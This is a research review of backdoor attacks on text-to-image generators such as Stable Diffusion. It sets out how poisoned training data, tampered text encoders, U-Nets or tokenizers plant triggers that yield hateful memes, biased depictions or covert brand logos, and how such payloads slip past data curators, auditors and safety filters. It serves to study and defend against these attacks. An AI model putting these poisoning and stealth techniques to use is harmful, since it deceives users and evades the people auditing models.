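# Malicious payloads in backdoored image generators: unsafe content, bias and covert advertising

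## How an image generator is tampered with, and who might notice

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or OpenAI's DALL·E, turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers train the underlying neural networks on very large collections of captioned images, usually gathered from the web with little checking, and other companies and individuals then build on the finished models. An attacker who can reach the training data or the model itself can plant a backdoor, a hidden change that leaves the model working normally on ordinary prompts but makes it produce what the attacker chose when a prompt contains a certain word, character or phrase.

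The word or phrase that sets off the hidden behaviour is the trigger, and the behaviour is the payload. Payloads range from explicit pictures to a coffee chain's logo on a cup. The payload strongly affects whether anybody finds out, because a grossly wrong picture makes people suspicious while a logo looks like an ordinary detail.

### From prompt to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to an image and have a neural network predict the noise. *BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) gives the quantity that training minimises as the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where ε is the noise, x_t is the image after t steps of added noise, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. A network that predicts noise well can also remove it, so it can turn pure noise step by step into something that looks like a photograph.

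Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, set out how Stable Diffusion, an open model that researchers often attack in their experiments, does this for a given prompt:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of numbers, its embedding. Stable Diffusion borrows the encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions so that matching pairs receive similar numbers.
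2. The program draws a random starting point, a small grid of noise.
3. A denoising network, the U-Net, removes a little of the noise at each of many steps, and the embedding steers every step towards the prompt.
4. A decoder converts the cleaned-up grid into a full-size picture.

The starting noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and a payload can appear in only some of them.

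Attackers have tampered with several of these parts. Vice and colleagues changed the tokenizer (the routine that cuts the prompt into units for the encoder), the text encoder and the denoising network in turn. *PEPPER* (2025), a paper on defences, sorts earlier attacks into those on the encoder and those on the U-Net. An altered encoder produces the wrong numbers to represent the prompt before image generation starts, whereas an altered U-Net receives the right numbers but generates the wrong image from them.

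### What the attacker trains for

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences, reduce these attacks to a single training objective. Leaving aside triggers hidden in the starting noise, and payloads that consist of one fixed image, the attacker minimises

α · ‖M′(triggered prompt) − M(target prompt)‖² + γ · ‖M′(ordinary prompt) − M(ordinary prompt)‖²

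where M is the clean model, M′ is the tampered one, and α and γ are weights. The first term pulls the triggered picture towards whatever the clean model would draw for a text of the attacker's choosing. If the target text replaces "dog" with "cat", a user who asks for a dog and happens to include the trigger gets a cat. The second term penalises any departure from the clean model on ordinary prompts, which means that the attacker is training the model to pass exactly the kind of test that a buyer or a platform would normally run.

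Lin and colleagues classify payloads by form: a fixed image, a patch stuck onto the picture, an added object, a replaced object or a changed style. The content matters more to the people who see the pictures, and it falls into three types: unsafe content, bias and covert advertising.

- **Unsafe content.** Wu and colleagues tampered with Stable Diffusion so that the prompt "a photo of a cat" gave pictures resembling Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that circulates as a hateful meme.
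- **Bias.** Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, made a model that answered a request for a president writing a letter with a bald president in a red tie. Their trigger was a pair of ordinary words, which had to appear together.
- **Brand placement.** Vice and colleagues made the word "coffee" bring up coffee with a Starbucks logo.

The subject of the prompt disappears in the cat example but remains in the president and coffee examples, where the payload determines only details that the prompt left open, such as hair, clothes or the print on a cup. A clean model also has to fill in those details, so a single picture gives little reason for suspicion. Some attackers use no trigger, so the payload can appear for any prompt. Strictly speaking, that is not a backdoor, though the purpose is the same.

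### How the tampering gets in

One way to tamper with an image generator is through its training data. An attacker prepares poisoned samples, which are image and caption pairs that teach the model the payload, and puts them online in the hope that a developer's web crawler will collect them. Naseh and colleagues also consider an insider at the developer who adds the samples directly.

A second route is to publish a tampered model for others to download. Training a generator from scratch is expensive, so many services start from a model that someone else has published on a platform such as Hugging Face, or pay an outside firm to do the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Wu and colleagues cite as a precedent a language model that somebody uploaded to Hugging Face, which stated one false fact and otherwise answered accurately. Attackers can also tamper with the software around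 a generator. In the simplest attack that Vice and colleagues describe, a function hidden in a software kit swaps or adds words in the user's prompt without changing the neural networks.

The provider can also be the attacker. Vice and colleagues imagine a fast-food corporation, X-Co, that offers a technology company, Y-Tech, more advertising revenue if X-Co's branding appears whenever a user of Y-Tech's generator asks for a burger. Y-Tech keeps the branding subtle to avoid a backlash. This attack requires no break-in, and the people best placed to find the payload work for the company that put it there.

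### Who might notice

Three kinds of people could catch a payload, and each has different material to go on.

The user has only one or a few images, rarely has a clean model's output for the same prompt to compare them with, and doesn't know what an attacker might have wanted. They can notice a frog where they asked for a cat, but they can notice that every president wears a red tie only if they generate enough images of presidents.

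The data curator, who checks what goes into training, can see the image and caption pairs. A common automatic check discards pairs whose image and caption embeddings are too far apart; for LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images, the cut-off was a cosine similarity of 0.3. This check is meant to remove mismatches such as a hateful cartoon captioned "a photo of a cat", but subtler payloads can pass it. Naseh and colleagues generated pictures of bald presidents in red ties and left the baldness and the tie out of the captions, and about 80% of their generated images passed the 0.3 test. Each of those captions is true but incomplete, so the curator would have to spot a pattern across many pairs. The poisoned pairs can also be a small fraction of the data; the same team mixed 400 of them into as many as 200,000 pairs and still measured a bias well above the clean model's.

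Some attacks use no training images, so there is no dataset to check. EvilEdit, for example, directly rewrites a few of the model's internal weights, which took under 17 seconds when Lin and colleagues timed it. When a service downloads a model altered this way, the auditor has to find the tampering in the model itself.

The model auditor has the finished model and can generate as many pictures as time and money allow, ideally comparing them with a clean model's, but does not know the trigger. Naseh and colleagues argue that two-word triggers make it impractical to try every combination, and the rarer the payload, the more pictures the auditor needs. The auditor may still notice a careless attack without knowing the trigger. Wu and colleagues found that their first, simple attack also produced hateful memes for prompts they had not targeted, which they call side effects.

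### How researchers measure a payload

The most common measure in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of pictures from triggered prompts that show the payload. The rate depends on who or what judges the pictures. For EvilEdit with "dog" as the subject and "cat" as the payload, Lin and colleagues got 37.1% with an image classifier that has a fixed list of labels and 61.1% with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

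Bias needs a different measure, because clean models are biased too. Naseh and colleagues define the bias rate as the share of all generated pictures that show the chosen attribute, and they compute it for both the clean and the tampered model. On varied prompts about a president writing, one clean version of Stable Diffusion produced the bald man with the red tie 12.0% of the time, and the rate rose to 64.6% after the attack. The attack's effect is the difference between the two rates, which an auditor cannot calculate without a clean model.

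The benchmark uses GPT-4o, a vision-language model that can answer questions about a picture, as its judge. Lin and colleagues have it turn the prompt and the payload into yes-or-no questions ("Does this image contain any dog?") and count the answers. They can also use this method to check whether the rest of the prompt survived. One attack on the text encoder put the cat in 96.8% of triggered pictures but preserved only 5.5% of the other things the prompts had asked for. Although an attacker could call that a success, a user would probably see at once that something had gone wrong.

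Judges of this kind are fairly reliable at the task they receive. Naseh and colleagues compared theirs, an open model called LLaVA, with human raters on 500 pictures. The two gave the same verdict on 97.6% of pictures for a racial bias and on 90.4% for an added item of clothing. For the clothing, both reached the same total, 73.4%, because their disagreements on nearly one picture in ten cancelled out. The raters, like LLaVA, were given the attribute to look for. Their agreement shows that people can see the payload when asked about it, but not whether they would notice it unprompted.

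To check that a tampered model still works on ordinary prompts, researchers often use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It runs two sets of pictures through an image-recognition network, summarises each set by the average and spread of the network's outputs, and measures the distance between the summaries, so a lower score is better. Wu and colleagues generate one picture for each of 2,000 captions from a standard collection of photographs, compare the results with the real photographs, and treat a rise over the clean model's FID as a sign that the attack is no longer stealthy. FID can detect side effects that spoil many pictures, but it is little use for detecting a good brand payload, because coffee with a logo still looks like a photograph of coffee. Vice and colleagues chose other measures for that reason. A test on ordinary captions may also never include the trigger.

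### What a good CLIP score means

The CLIP score is the figure most open to misreading. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues proposed it in *CLIPScore* (2021) for grading image captions. CLIP turns the picture and the text into two vectors, v and c, and the score is 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0), so it rises as the two point in more similar directions. Many later papers report the cosine without the factor of 2.5. The score agreed with human ratings of captions better than older automatic measures did. When true captions were compared with copies in which one noun had been replaced with a wrong one, the score was higher for the true caption 87.2% of the time. It is a decent test of whether a picture contains what the text mentions.

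Papers on backdoors also use the CLIP score as evidence of stealth. Naseh and colleagues reason that as long as a picture contains everything in the prompt, "users tend to overlook other aspects", and they treat a steady CLIP score as a sign that the bias will go undetected. They did not test this on users, and the CLIP score cannot replace such a test. In their results, the rate of bald presidents in red ties rose from 12.0% to 64.6%, while the average CLIP score only fell from 19.8 to 19.7. The prompts don't mention ties, so adding one barely affects the score. The paper also expects users to become suspicious if the bias rate comes close to 100%, but there is no reason to think the CLIP score would fall by much in that case either.

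A backdoor can also damage results for ordinary prompts related to its payload, and average scores can miss this. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, re-examined an attack on the text encoder whose payload was a black-and-white style. Earlier work had reported a small drop in the average CLIP score, from about 0.30 to 0.28. Chen and Zhu tested trigger-free prompts close to the payload, such as "a black and white photo of a cat", and found drops of up to 0.10, with the tampered model sometimes returning colour pictures. Scores for unrelated prompts barely changed, and since these make up nearly all of a general test set, the average stayed high. The damage depends on the attack. They found no significant overall shift when the payload was a dog, and an attack that added one new word to the encoder's vocabulary without changing its weights did little harm to related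 prompts. Where such damage exists, an auditor may be able to detect the tampering without knowing the trigger.

### What a safety filter does

A safety filter is a separate check that blocks prompts or finished pictures judged unsafe. If harmless words such as "a photo of a cat" trigger the payload, the prompt will pass any prompt filter, so only a filter on pictures could block the result.

Stable Diffusion's built-in image checker is the best-studied example. Its developers released it in 2022 without documentation, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its design from the code. Before the user sees a picture, CLIP turns it into an embedding, and the checker computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and 17 stored ones. Each stored embedding represents a sensitive concept and has its own threshold. If any similarity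 exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image. If a picture comes close to any of three further "special care" concepts, all depictions of children, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds.

The developers had published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that all 17 concern nudity and sexual content. None covers violence or gore, and the checker let pictures of both through. It also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden instead. Two years later, *DiffGuard* (2024) still described it as the only open-source checker made for diffusion models, and the developers still had not explained its concepts.

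Other checkers work similarly. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses NudeNet, a detector that reports a finding when its confidence is high enough, and Q16, which compares a picture's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of safety prompts. A checker's coverage therefore depends on what its makers thought to include. Wu and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's checker rates Pepe the Frog as safe, although the picture is hateful to the people it targets. A president in a red tie or a branded cup of coffee also matches none of its 17 concepts, and adding such things to the list would block many innocent pictures.

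## 2022 to 2023: from obviously wrong pictures to brands on ordinary words

In the first published backdoor attacks on text-to-image generators, the triggered picture plainly did not match the prompt. A user who asked for a boat on a lake got a picture of the singer Rick Astley, and a user who asked for a beautiful car got a picture of a dog. In July 2023 Vice and colleagues proposed a less conspicuous payload, in which a user who asks for a burger gets a burger with McDonald's branding. They argued that users would not notice the manipulation but did not test this on anyone.

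### Replacing the whole picture

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, presented what they describe as the first backdoor attack on the text encoder of an image generator. The title refers to an internet prank that tricks people into watching a Rick Astley music video. In one example, a prompt asks for a boat on a lake, but one "o" is Cyrillic rather than Latin. The two letters look identical on screen, but computers store them as different characters. When the tampered encoder receives the Cyrillic letter, it outputs the embedding for a prompt about Astley, and the rest of Stable Diffusion, which the attacker has not changed, draws what that embedding describes.

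To plant the backdoor, the team froze one copy of the CLIP text encoder and trained another with the usual two-part objective, comparing embeddings instead of pictures. When the team left out the part that protects ordinary prompts, the encoder's accuracy at labelling photographs from a standard test set fell from about 70% to about 2%. With both parts, accuracy stayed at 69.2% and the FID rose only from 17.05 to 17.54. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes.

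The triggered pictures matched the attacker's text about as well as pictures the clean model generates directly from such texts, with average CLIP similarities of 0.31 and 0.30. One swapped letter was usually enough, though traces of the original prompt sometimes remained until the researchers swapped several. The researchers also put 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger character, into a single encoder, and the triggers still produced the intended pictures.

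People rarely type a Cyrillic letter into an English prompt by accident, so the attacker also needs a way to get the trigger into other people's prompts. Struppek and colleagues suggest distributing a malicious tool that offers to improve prompts, or spreading tampered prompts online. A user who retyped a tampered prompt would lose the trigger and get the boat the prompt describes.

A defender can also exploit the fact that this payload's trigger leads to the same subject whatever else the user wrote. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) describes older detection methods, designed for classifiers, that rely on the output staying largely the same when the rest of the input changes. This holds for a trigger that always produces Rick Astley, but not for payloads that change only one object or a small patch, because the rest of the picture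 still varies with the prompt.

### Swapping one object for another

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, trained the U-Net and left the text encoder unchanged. They thought attacks on the encoder had limited power to change pictures because such attacks don't alter the denoising process. One of their payloads replaces a dog with a cat and keeps everything else, so a triggered request for a dog sitting in an overturned umbrella produces a cat sitting in one.

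For this payload they took 250 captioned pictures of cats, changed "cat" to "dog" in the captions and added the trigger. They then trained the U-Net to predict, from the altered caption, the same noise that a frozen clean copy predicts from the true caption. They also trained it on 250 pictures of dogs with normal captions, so that requests without the trigger would still produce dogs. The swap also worked for words they had not used in training. A triggered request for a puppy produced a kitten, which suggests that the network had linked the two concepts and not just the two words.

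Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the swapped object, and found it in 65.8% of triggered pictures for dogs and cats and in 73.0% for motorbikes and bicycles. FID did not get worse. Their main trigger was an invisible zero-width character. When they tried an everyday phrase instead, in a test with another payload, the payload also appeared for prompts that contained only part of the phrase, and they had to retrain the model on partial phrases to stop this. Ordinary words can therefore work as triggers, but they are more likely to set off the payload by accident.

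Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, planted a backdoor with only four to six pictures. Personalization teaches a generator about a particular thing, such as somebody's own dog, from a few photographs and ties it to a word or phrase. Huang and colleagues used photographs that did not match the phrase. After training on photographs of a Chow Chow with the phrase "beautiful car", the model drew the dog whenever a prompt contained that phrase. It still drew cars and dogs normally when the prompt mentioned them in other words.

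How well this worked depended on the personalization method. Textual Inversion, which adds a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary, produced the wrong object in 99% to 100% of triggered pictures. DreamBooth, which adjusts the denoising network and uses existing dictionary entries, did so in 44% to 100% and also damaged the model. For ordinary requests such as a photo of a clock, the models backdoored with DreamBooth produced the right object 6% to 43% of the time on average, depending on the object, compared with at least 94% for the clean model. An auditor would find this damage without knowing the trigger.

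Huang and colleagues report 99.3% for their preferred method against 69.4% for the attack by Zhai and colleagues. The 69.4% figure is the average of the two object swaps in the earlier paper, so it probably comes from there and not from a new run. The two teams used different objects and classifiers, which may partly explain the gap.

A defender with access to the model can check its dictionary for signs of the Textual Inversion attack, because only a new entry can be the trigger. Huang and colleagues still consider this difficult, since the dictionary has tens of thousands of entries and the victim does not know which are new. But an auditor who has the original model's dictionary should be able to find the new entries by comparing the two. The U-Net attack adds no entry, and further training on normal data may not remove it. Zhai and colleagues trained a tampered model on such data for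 another 10,000 steps, as a company might when adapting a downloaded model, and the payload remained. It disappeared quickly only when they put the trigger at the start of some training captions, which a victim could not do without knowing the trigger.

### Patches, styles and small additions

Some early payloads kept the subject of the prompt. Zhai and colleagues made the model stamp a fixed image (a landscape, a letter "M" or a line drawing of a smiling face) on the upper left of each triggered picture. This payload was the easiest to teach, with success rates between 88.5% and 98.8%, but the stamp is very easy to see. They also made the model produce triggered pictures as black-and-white photographs, watercolours or oil paintings, which worked in 60.1% to 75.7% of cases.

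A similar second attack by Struppek and colleagues adds an attribute to the prompt instead of replacing it. The attributes included painting styles, hats, cigarettes and moustaches. The attack sometimes failed when the prompt named a celebrity, because the model strongly associated the name with a particular appearance.

They also used the ordinary word "male" as a trigger, retraining the encoder so that the word added an extra attribute wherever it appeared, while prompts without it gave normal pictures. In another test, they mapped politicians' names to other politicians and celebrities. They describe the "male" trigger as a way to "induce subtle biases" without changing the overall content, which is close to what later researchers did with race, clothing and politics. However, they showed only example pictures and did not count how often the attribute appeared or compare that rate with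 the clean model's.

### The harms they imagined and the payloads they tested

All three teams justified their work by pointing to serious harms, but none of them measured a harmful payload.

| Paper | Harms the authors imagined | Payloads they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | Pornography, violence, propaganda, discrimination against groups | Rick Astley, a propaganda poster of Albert Einstein, a large knife, art styles, hats, moustaches |
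| Zhai and colleagues | Pornography that gets past a filter, offensive and inflammatory pictures | Corner patches, a cat for a dog, a bicycle for a motorbike, art styles |
| Huang and colleagues | Sexually explicit or politically sensitive pictures, such as one of a particular president | A particular backpack, can, clock, bowl or dog |

Struppek and colleagues say they chose non-offensive examples. The methods would probably carry over to worse content, since the training works the same way whatever text or pictures the attacker picks, but two things could prevent this. First, the model must be able to draw the content, and the paper points out that a backdoor aimed at a concept fails if the developer has filtered that concept out of the training data. Second, a service may check finished pictures with a safety filter, which none of these experiments included.

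Struppek and colleagues also used their method as a safety measure. They made words associated with nudity the triggers and an empty text the payload, so that the encoder ignored those words. Other prompts, such as one for a person taking a shower, could still produce nude images.

### Why a user would see that something was wrong

A user who asks for a car and gets a picture of a dog can see the error without a clean model or a second picture for comparison. The same applies to a smiling face in the corner of a landscape. A change of style is less clear-cut, because a user who did not specify a style may accept a watercolour, but one who wanted a photograph will notice.

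Image generators make mistakes, so a user who gets one strange picture will probably just try again rather than suspect an attack. If a copied prompt contains an invisible character, trying again gives the same wrong result, while retyping the prompt gives a normal one. Few users would work out why, but they would stop using the prompt, or perhaps the model. One picture may be enough for an attacker who wants to shock people, but an attacker who wants to influence them over a long period needs them to keep the pictures and go on using the model.

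### A burger that is still a burger

Vice and colleagues argue that the payloads of earlier attacks, including that of Zhai and colleagues, are impractical because the person looking at the picture will easily notice them. They call this kind of payload "generation of irrelevant content". Their alternative keeps the subject of the prompt and adds a brand that goes with it, such as McDonald's for a burger, Starbucks for coffee or Coca-Cola for a drink. Such a payload is prompt-faithful, meaning that the picture still shows what the user asked for.

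The trigger is then an ordinary word that users type anyway, so the attacker no longer has to insert a strange character into anyone's prompt, and everyone who asks for coffee is exposed. This fits the paper's scenario of X-Co and Y-Tech, which Vice and colleagues generalise to three parties: an adversary X who wants influence, an agent Y who controls the model, and an audience Z. X and Y want to change how Z feels about a product. Vice and colleagues suggest that the same arrangement could serve political ends. As a commercial precedent, they mention Google's generative search, which had started to include advertisements in its answers.

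The team built a dataset called Marketable Foods to teach the models the brands. They collected about 3,000 stock images with a web crawler and removed those with no logo, a competitor's brand or the wrong object, such as a building with a small logo. That left 1,376 pictures: 257 of McDonald's burgers, 618 of Coca-Cola drinks and 501 of Starbucks coffee. They used 250 from each group to plant the payloads.

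For the attack on the U-Net, the captions were the plain words "burger", "drink" and "coffee". A picture of a Starbucks cup captioned "coffee" is correctly labelled even though the caption omits the brand, so a data curator looking for mismatches, such as a cat captioned as a dog, would not find one. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a 2026 paper, describes attacks that rely on such mismatches as "often easily detectable". Vice and colleagues did not try to get their pictures past a curator, though, because in their scenario the attacker trains the model and then releases it.

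### Three places to plant the brand

Vice and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF, three open generators. They tried three attacks on each and named the attacks by how deep in the generator the change lies.

- **Surface.** The attacker alters the tokenizer, so that the word "burger" brings the brand into the prompt. An auditor who examined only the networks' weights would find nothing. The team concedes that an expert could easily spot the extra code, but thinks that less experienced users would miss it inside a large software package.
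- **Shallow.** The attacker fine-tunes the text encoder on the branded pictures.
- **Deep.** The attacker fine-tunes the U-Net on them instead.

The surface attack only changes the words, so it can work only if the generator can already depict the brand. In the other two attacks, the attacker also supplies pictures of the brand.

### How they measured it

The team took everyday captions that mention burgers, coffee or drinks from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and generated about 21,000 pictures. In place of FID they proposed five measures of their own:

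1. *Classifier success.* A clean copy of CLIP sorts each picture into one of three classes: the ordinary product, the brand, or anything else. The measure is the share of pictures in the brand class.
2. *Caption success.* BLIP, a model that describes pictures in words, writes a caption for each picture. The measure is the share of captions that contain the brand.
3. *Robustness.* This is the share of pictures that CLIP puts in either the product class or the brand class, and it is meant to show that the subject of the prompt has survived.
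4. *Confidence.* This is the average probability that CLIP assigns to the brand.
5. *Change in utility.* For prompts without the trigger word, CLIP estimates how well each picture fits its prompt. The measure is the difference between the clean and the tampered model.

Vice and colleagues report the factor by which each attack raised the brand rate, but they do not list the clean models' rates next to the main results. The clean rates in the table below are the attacked models' rates divided by that factor.

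| Generator | Part attacked | Brand pictures, clean model | Brand pictures, tampered model | Captions with the brand, tampered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Tokenizer | about 14% | 47.2% | 11.8% |
| Stable Diffusion | Text encoder | about 14% | 87.9% | 39.4% |
| Stable Diffusion | U-Net | about 14% | 75.7% | 25.0% |
| Kandinsky | Tokenizer | about 17% | 69.8% | 20.5% |
| Kandinsky | Text encoder | about 17% | 68.7% | 25.1% |
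| Kandinsky | U-Net | about 17% | 59.8% | 29.0% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Tokenizer | about 22% | 87.5% | 34.3% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Text encoder | about 22% | 71.4% | 17.1% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | U-Net | about 22% | 66.8% | 7.8% |

The paper's summary claims that the attacks raised the bias towards the brands by more than five times. That is true of two of the nine results, the attacks on Stable Diffusion's text encoder (6.15 times) and U-Net (5.30 times). In the other seven, the rate was roughly three to four times the clean one. The paper's factor of 2.30 for the tokenizer attack on Stable Diffusion also looks like a mistake, because the rate after the attack, 47.2%, is about 3.3 times the clean rate of 14%. The paper may give the increase there and the ratio everywhere else.

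The attack on the text encoder beat the attack on the U-Net in all three generators. This counts against the view of Zhai and colleagues that tampering with the encoder achieves little, though the comparison is loose because Vice and colleagues trained the different parts for different lengths of time. The tokenizer attack on DeepFloyd-IF reached 87.5% without any training. Vice and colleagues conclude that the developers' training data already contained pictures labelled with these brands. If so, an attacker who can edit the prompt on its way to the model needs no poisoned data.

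Utility changed by at most 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by exactly 0 for the tokenizer attacks, which do not modify the networks. Ordinary prompts therefore still worked on average, but the average can hide damage to neighbouring words such as "tea", as later results from Chen and Zhu suggest.

### Irrelevant and faithful payloads get the same score

For comparison with earlier work, the team also planted payloads unrelated to the prompt in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The triggers were odd codes that resembled the words "cat", "tree" and "bike", and the payloads were the three brands. For example, a prompt about a cat on a sofa that included the code for "cat" was likely to produce a picture of McDonald's food. CLIP classified 87.0% of 1,600 pictures generated with these triggers as showing the brand.

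The faithful version, also planted in the text encoder, scored 87.9%. The two rates are almost the same, although a user would immediately recognise the first payload as a mistake and might accept the second. An attack success rate measures how reliably a payload appears, but not whether it fits the prompt.

Robustness was supposed to fill this gap. It was between 87% and 99% for the faithful attacks, which the paper presents as a sign that the attacks are imperceptible. But a picture counts as robust if CLIP assigns it to the brand, whether or not the product is there, so a picture of the McDonald's arches with no burger could count as a success. The rate was also higher for the tampered models than for the clean ones, by 17% to 30% in relative terms. This may be because the COCO captions often mention a drink only in passing, and the tampered models made the drink and its logo more prominent.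 If so, some of these pictures follow the prompt less closely than the clean model's did.

### Would anybody notice a famous logo?

Vice and colleagues did not test whether people notice the branding. They justify their design by saying that a human observer usually judges the result, yet they avoid human evaluation because it "can be subjective or biased". Their claim that such pictures could influence people subconsciously is also untested.

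The captions are the closest thing to evidence. BLIP mentioned the brand in only 8% to 39% of pictures, much less often than CLIP detected it. The paper interprets this as a sign that a successful attack may go undetected by a captioning tool. However, each caption was limited to the length of the original prompt, and a short description of a man at a table with a cup of coffee has little room for the name on the cup. The gap reflects what a captioning model includes in a short sentence, and people may see a logo without thinking it worth mentioning.

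The logos are visible. The team removed every training picture without one, and the three brands are among the best known in the world. The attacker might still escape suspicion, because a user who sees a logo on a coffee cup could reasonably think that the model has seen a lot of Starbucks advertising. The web is full of photographs of Starbucks cups, and according to CLIP the clean models already produced brand pictures about 14% to 22% of the time. Those rates may be somewhat too high, since CLIP had only three classes to choose from and might classify a plain red cup as Coca-Cola, but the paper also comments on this tendency.

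This explanation becomes weaker as the user generates more pictures. At the rates for Stable Diffusion's text encoder, four pictures of coffee, burgers or drinks would include on average 3.5 brand pictures from the tampered model and 0.6 from the clean one. How well the explanation holds also depends on what the pictures are for. Someone illustrating a message to a friend may not mind the logo, but a small café owner who wants a poster will reject the picture at once. "Drink" also covers tea, beer and water, so a model that keeps producing Coca-Cola may look odder than one that puts a logo on a burger. The paper notes that an attacker could accept a lower success rate to make the attack less noticeable.

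An auditor is more likely to find this trigger than those of the earlier attacks, because anyone testing an image generator might try "coffee" but would probably not guess an invisible character or a particular Cyrillic letter. An auditor who has a clean model and thinks to count logos can detect a jump from 14% to 88% in a few dozen pictures. Without a clean model, the auditor has to judge, as a user would, whether Starbucks cups appear too often.

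When a journal published the work by Vice and colleagues in 2024, others were already developing the idea. That year Naseh and colleagues, whose examples included Nike and Tesla, kept the payload faithful to the prompt but used two trigger words instead of one. In 2025 researchers dropped the trigger word and trained models to add logos to pictures whatever the prompt was about.

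## 2023 to 2025: hateful images from harmless prompts

In October 2023, Wu and colleagues tested a payload meant to hurt the person who sees it. An innocent user asks for a photo of a cat and gets a hateful meme. The user will notice that the picture is wrong, but the attacker still needs to hide the tampering from the company that deploys the model. The team put much of its effort into that problem and revised the paper as late as February 2025.

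### Aiming a meme at a community

Most earlier research on unsafe images was about users who deliberately search for prompts that produce them. These users harm others only if they spread the results. Wu and colleagues call this passive exploitation and describe their own attack as proactive, because the model delivers the image directly to the victim.

The trigger is a whole prompt made of ordinary words, which the attacker picks according to whom they want to reach. The paper's example is "a photo of a kippah", the head covering that Jewish men wear, paired with the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature. An attacker could look for suitable prompts by surveying users or reading public collections of prompts.

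The team tested "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" rather than the kippah example, or any other in which the prompt and the meme concern the same group, because they did not want to publish a finished attack. Their results therefore show how well a model learns to produce the wrong picture, but not how well an attacker can reach a chosen community.

They assume that the attacker controls the fine-tuning, so no outside curator sees the poisoned samples or runs a caption check on them.

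### How few pictures it takes

Wu and colleagues worked mainly with Stable Diffusion v2 and four cartoon memes: Pepe the Frog, Happy Merchant, Porky and Sheeeit. For each meme, they collected close variants from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and gave every picture the same harmless caption. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of these poisoned samples and generated 100 pictures per prompt with each copy.

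To score the results, they used the image encoder of BLIP, the captioning model, to turn each picture into an embedding. The score is the average similarity between the 100 generated pictures and the original meme:

S = (1/100) · Σ cos(E(xᵢ), E(m))

where xᵢ is a generated picture, m is the meme and E is the encoder. They also measured how well the pictures still matched the prompt, and how often BLIP recognised a cat in them. Both figures fell as the number of poisoned samples rose.

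Happy Merchant was the easiest meme to teach, with a score of 77.31% with five samples and 81.34% at its highest. Pepe the Frog scored only 52.85% with five samples, and the pictures mixed real cats with cats drawn in the meme's cartoon style. With 50 samples, the cats' ears and whiskers had almost gone and Pepe's red lips were prominent. In all the cases the team tried, the pictures closely resembled the meme with 20 samples.

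These percentages measure how similar the pictures are to the meme on average, not how often the attack succeeds. A score of 81.34% means that the pictures are very close to the meme, not that 81 in 100 show it. Unrelated pictures also score well above zero. The same encoder rated the clean model's cat pictures 60.49% similar to its truck pictures, so the five-sample score for Pepe is hard to interpret without looking at the pictures. The researchers looked at them, and their descriptions fit the scores.

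The attack also worked on other versions of Stable Diffusion. With Happy Merchant as the payload, it scored 82.37% on version 1.5, 80.93% on 2.0 and 79.70% on 2.1. The team could not fine-tune closed models such as DALL·E. They expect the attack to work on those models too, because they also turn a prompt into an embedding that steers the picture, but this is a guess.

### The meme spreads to other prompts

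A model that had learned to draw Happy Merchant for "cat" also drew it for "dog". The side effects extended beyond animals and common pets to "truck" and "airplane".

Wu and colleagues attribute the spread to how similar two concepts are in the model, which can differ from how similar people find them. They measured this conceptual similarity by having the clean model draw 100 pictures for each of two prompts, then averaging the cosine similarities between every picture in one set and every picture in the other. Of the words they tried, "truck" was the least similar to "cat", and it still scored 60.49%. Whether the attacker had targeted "cat" or "dog", prompts more similar to the target produced pictures that more closely resembled the meme.

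Three untargeted words for each target is a small sample. All the prompts also began with "a photo of a", as the poisoned captions did, so the model may partly have learned to connect the meme with that phrase. The damage also extended to ordinary captions from COCO, where the FID rose from 40.4 for the clean model to 91.9 for the model that drew Happy Merchant for "cat" and 84.7 for the one that drew it for "dog". Wu and colleagues note that researchers working at the same time on Nightshade, an attack that spoils a model's pictures for chosen prompts, saw a similar spread.

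More poisoned samples make the meme clearer and the tampering more obvious. In one example, the FID rose from 46.8 with five samples to 160.3 with 50. The team chose 20 as a compromise.

### One clean picture

To contain the spread, Wu and colleagues added one correct example, a photo of a dog captioned as a dog, to the 20 poisoned ones. After fine-tuning on this mixture, the model drew the meme for "cat" and dogs for "dog". It also drew normal trucks and airplanes again, although the fine-tuning data included no correct pictures of those. The correction seems to spread between related concepts in the same way as the poisoning.

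Both this result and a test in which the repair failed support the team's explanation better than the ranking of four words does. In that test, the team replaced the dog with ten pictures of cartoon automobiles, which are much further from the idea of a cat. The "cat" prompt then scored 81.19% for similarity to Happy Merchant, and the "dog" prompt scored 80.16%. The correct example has to be close to the targeted prompt, and an attacker can't think of every prompt in advance. The researchers accept that some side effects will probably remain.

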